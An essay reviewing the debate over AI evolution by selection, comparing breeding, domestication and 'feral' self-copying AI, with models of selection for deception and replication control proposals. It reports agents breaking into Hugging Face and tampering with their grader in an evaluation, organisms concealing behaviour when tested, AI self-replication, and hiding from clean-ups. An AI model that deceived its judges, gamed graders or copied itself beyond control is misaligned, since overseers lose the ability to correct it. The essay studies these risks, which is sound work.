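Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Spaniel breeding meets them too, so we can't infer much about which traits will spread from the fact that the conditions are met. To distinguish between cases that meet them, Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. Each dimension of this space is a way in which a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. AI systems are far from the textbook case on several dimensions.

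| | Textbook natural selection | AI systems today |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Small, mostly random changes | Planned changes, some of them very large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
| Copying errors | Rare but regular | Almost none when a computer copies a file |
| What decides success | Survival and reproduction in the wild | Tests, sales and developers' judgement |

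Boudry and Friederich care most about the selector's foresight. An engineer can reject a wing after calculating that it will break. Natural selection has no foresight, so a trait spreads if it helps its bearers leave descendants, and a drive to survive and gather resources nearly always does. But a breeder can refuse to breed from an animal that would thrive in the wild.

They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. AI systems undergo it in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but only the narrow sense, in which nobody chooses, supports the claim that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. This is a fair criticism of the step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness, but it doesn't refute Hendrycks's other argument, that competition will stop developers from choosing as carefully as they would like.

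### The comparison with domestication

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, because owners often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek as a result. AI companies likewise decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich expect them to weed out models that seem deceitful or power-hungry. They add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

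Boudry and Friederich also point out that air travel and nuclear power became safer despite competition. For example, the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to the airline Pan Am's bankruptcy. But everyone hears about a plane crash and knows which airline was responsible, and inspectors know what can go wrong with an aircraft. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers understand so little of its inner workings.

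A model that understood its situation might hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation is circular, because the model would have to be selfish already. Ofria's digital organisms suggest that prior selfishness isn't necessary. They had no motives to conceal, but selection led them to copy themselves slowly only when they were being tested, which was equivalent to concealment.

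Their reassurance holds only while people control the selection. Domestic animals that escape and breed without human control "go feral", and AI systems could do the same if they copied themselves without supervision and the copies varied. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous, though they think a superintelligent system would be more likely to design its own successors than to leave them to blind selection.

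### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the journal PNAS published a warning about evolvable AI by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. They use the term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control. They expect the ecosystem scenario to produce the kind of cheating and parasitism that appeared in Tierra.

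Breeding may not stay under control either. Farmers bred animals for traits such as coat colour, which didn't help them escape, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help the systems do so. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), selection for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to do it.

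Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that a system can gain skill without any inclination to escape. It is weaker evidence about general agents, because a chess program has no information about its operators, whereas developers train agents to find ways round obstacles. Dog breeders could also select for docility directly because bites are easy to notice, whereas an AI system may only appear docile.

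They also disagree about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards it. This program keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result on programming tasks. Boudry replies that people chose the tasks, so this is still breeding. He is right that people set the criterion of selection, but they no longer write the new versions, so they know less about what they are selecting.

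### Does imperfect control favour escape?

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control will select for the ability to evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet and one in a thousand is good at hiding. A clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the good hiders. That leaves 9,990 ordinary copies and 500 hiders, which raises the hiders' share from 0.1 per cent to nearly 5 per cent. After a second clean-up at the same rates, their share is about 71 per cent.

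However, only about 350 copies remain, and the number of hiders has fallen from 1,000 to 250. The clean-ups fail only if the hiders multiply faster than people delete them, which here means more than doubling between clean-ups. A measure can therefore be worth taking even if it favours the copies that escape it.

Boudry expects a long contest between feral AI and its hunters, with no permanent winner. In a comment under one of his essays, he notes that computer viruses and worms have been spreading since the 1980s without taking over the internet. That record is less reassuring about software that evolves than about software that only copies itself. As he and Friederich had noted, most computer viruses have no source of new variants. People write most of the improvements, so defenders have had little experience with programs that improve by selection.

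He also observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Parasites depend on their hosts, and for now AI systems likewise need people to run power stations and repair computers. If AI systems stopped needing people, this limit on harm would disappear, and they could still compete with people for resources such as electricity.

### Copying without evolving

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's essay in July 2026, together with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They accept that this ability didn't evolve, but say that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario.

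However, Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model that copies its weights exactly can't evolve, because the copies don't differ. Hintze tried other methods with tiny models. In one, a model writes out a program that trains a new model to write out the same program. The model's random sampling sometimes produces errors, which act as mutations. In three successive generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and none of the altered programs worked. When Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores, a harmless error in the comments passed to later generations. In further experiments, selection improved such programs.

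Five of nine leading AI models wrote a working program of this kind when asked. But the offspring of these programs can do almost nothing except reproduce. A useful language model would also have to train its offspring to have its other abilities. Even for one of the smallest real language models, this took billions of pieces of text and days of computing, and the offspring gained only some of those abilities. Hintze considers the method infeasible for large models at present. Copying the weights and training each copy further on a changing collection of texts would take less computing, but Hintze didn't test this. Copies with identical weights could also carry different notes, as agents with memory files already do. So self-copying removes one obstacle to evolution in the wild, but it doesn't establish that large models can pass on differences that help them spread.

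### Testing and precaution

*Reply to Boudry* also argues that people can judge complex AI systems only by what they do, so tests may miss rare disasters. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below three in 10,000. At just under that rate, a billion uses could still produce nearly 300,000 failures.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But a fault in a model appears in every copy of it, unlike a fault in a single dog. Boudry also argues that a released model can't be deceptive in the biological sense, because its spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That is true if nobody retrains it, but if a company trains the next version on users' ratings, misleading answers that please people can spread.

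Their disagreement about precaution is partly about values. Müller and colleagues say that when society could collapse, governments should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider credible. Boudry objects that caution can also cause deaths, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of more polluting fuels. He accepts that a stricter rule may make sense for disasters that nobody could reverse, but neither his argument nor theirs is evidence of how close such a disaster is.

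### Proposals to control replication

Despite this, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. Müller and colleagues also want to restrict replication in general, treat variants of models as genetic material, and change the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. The summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research calls for "absolute and complete" centralised human control of reproduction. Nobody can achieve that for models whose weights are already free to download. But judging by the arithmetic of the clean-ups, partial control can help, provided it removes copies faster than they multiply.

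Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a way to measure when a system can evolve. They would check for five properties:

- The system can start new copies or instances.
- Prompts, memories, tools or changes to the weights persist from one copy to another.
- Something alters them, such as further training or the system's own editing.
- Rewards, sales or survival favour some alterations over others.
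- The system has access to things such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The first four are close to the conditions for selection to act on any loop. Access to the outside world affects how much damage the result could do. Rana and Singh would require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and forbid agents to obtain cloud computers or deploy themselves unsupervised. These rules are workable but set no thresholds, such as how much inherited memory is too much.

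### Breeders who measure a proxy

A breeder who has complete control over reproduction can still select for the wrong trait. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each AI gets. If deceiving the people who judge it increases an AI's fitness beyond what its capability provides, selection favours both capability and deception.

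The Price equation can show how usefulness and deception compete. Suppose each AI gets computing power in proportion to a score, which is the sum of its usefulness and the undeserved credit it gets by misleading its judges. If the two vary independently and successors inherit both, the average of each rises in proportion to its variance. With standard deviations of 10 points for usefulness and 5 for undeserved credit, usefulness rises four times as fast. If selection then removes the weaker systems, and the standard deviation of usefulness falls to 3 while the other stays at 5, undeserved credit rises nearly three times as fast as usefulness. Selection on a flawed score can therefore work well at first and later favour mainly deception, even if the judges are no easier to fool than before.

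Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. An AI would then gain nothing by charming a judge, although it might still exploit a fault in the test. The test may also leave out something important. Harris shows that if there is no limit to how much harm a system can do, the result can be catastrophic even at maximum fitness.

Control over reproduction also does not guarantee that fitness will rise, since an AI may design successors worse than itself. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value if that value is finite and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that only ever copies itself. Such copies eventually take over. Hintze similarly expects replicators that can copy themselves perfectly to do so and stop evolving. In Harris's model, though, this happens only after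 selection has found designs close to the best, as measured by whatever people chose to reward.

### Buyers who can't see the trait

Customers may also select for a trait that none of them can see. Suppose a cautious bookkeeping agent checks with its owner before making large payments, while a hasty one doesn't and gets more work done. Buyers compare only the amount of work, and the ratio of the hasty agent's customers to the cautious agent's grows by 10 per cent in each round of buying. If each starts with half the market, the hasty agent has 72 per cent after ten rounds. Its share is still 72 per cent if it also ruins one in a thousand of its customers each round, provided that only the ruined customers leave.

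The cautious agent would start to win if the hasty one lost more than an eleventh of its customers in each round because of disasters. At one disaster per thousand customers, each disaster would have to drive away about 90 other customers. Plane crashes can have that effect because everyone hears about them, but a company that loses money through its own software has good reason to keep quiet.

Boudry would call this breeding, since people do the choosing. He argues that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish, just as it produced many kinds of dog. That is plausible for traits that buyers notice and disagree about. But if every buyer overlooks the same trait, their choices can all push it in the same direction, however many buyers there are.

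This case resembles what Darwin called unconscious selection, which falls between deliberate breeding and selection by circumstance. People control which agents spread, but nobody chooses haste. We therefore have to ask, for each trait, who or what is selecting for it. For example, a company might deliberately breed an agent for accuracy while its customers' habits make the agent harder to remove.

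### People and AI as one unit

Selection might also act on people and AI as a single unit. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether the growing dependence between people and AI could lead to this. Biologists call such a change a major transition. One occurred when single cells began to live and reproduce as parts of larger bodies, which allowed selection to act on whole bodies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight major transitions in nearly 4 billion years.

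Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests a simple way for selection to act on people and AI together. Children already inherit their parents' genes. If families also copied the algorithms on the parents' AI devices to their children's, a successful combination of people and AI could pass from one generation to the next. Families whose AI helped them raise more children would become more common, and so would their AI.

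An AI that could spread only in this way would depend on its family's success, so selection would favour helping the family, at least with having and raising children, but not necessarily making the family happy. Selection would also be very slow. Even a combination with a 10 per cent advantage would need about 48 human generations, or roughly 1,400 years, to spread from 1 per cent of families to half. At the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a device would receive about 150 major updates per generation. Unless families could keep their own versions, the company's choices would matter far more than inheritance.

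According to the 2025 paper's press release on the German science news service idw, many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy, and the outcome for people will depend more on societies, governments and institutions than on the technology. Selection could also act on a person and an AI as one unit without their forming a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation a single mind would require.

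### Selection that rewards good conduct

Selection can favour good behaviour if the environment rewards it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents that sometimes have to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. It begins with an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Some agents refused to take part or helped others for no benefit to themselves. Brennan and colleagues don't claim to know how the agents acquired any of this behaviour.

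In their mathematical model, all copies of an agent face the same situation in each generation, and only those that take the rewarded action leave descendants. Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent. If every copy always completes the task, each has the best possible chance of a reward, but the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct. If a share p of the copies complete the task, and each rewarded copy leaves two descendants, the line's long-run growth factor per generation is

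2p^0.8(1 − p)^0.2

The line grows fastest when p is 0.8, by about 21 per cent per generation. It grows by about 5 per cent if p is 0.95, and not at all if p is 0.5. Selection therefore favours a mixture that matches how often the environment rewards each action. If people never reward breaking the rule in a certain kind of situation, the best share of rule-breakers there is zero.

An agent can learn these proportions from experience. Brennan and colleagues call this socialisation when people supply the rewards. Later training can undo it. Suppose an agent has seen people reward good conduct 1,000 times, and now breaks the rule as often as its experience suggests that doing so will be rewarded. After ten rounds of training that reward only the task, it breaks the rule about 1 per cent of the time, and after 1,000 rounds, half the time. If it remembers only its latest 100 experiences, it breaks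 the rule half the time after just 50 rounds. A fixed prohibition may be safer where a single violation would be disastrous, because later experience can't weaken it, although experience also can't correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

Experiments with small neural networks illustrate these effects but don't show that large language models learn in the same way. The environment can also reinforce bad conduct, so people who reward rule-breaking a fifth of the time should expect it to occur that often.

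The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that all copies face the same situation. In a real market, each copy might serve a different customer. Suppose 80 per cent of customers always reward completing the task, 20 per cent always reward following the rule, and the agents can't tell them apart. In each generation, 80 per cent of the copies in a line that always completes the task survive to reproduce, compared with only 68 per cent in a line with the 80/20 mixture. Selection therefore eliminates the copies that follow the rule, even though 20 per cent of customers reward doing so.
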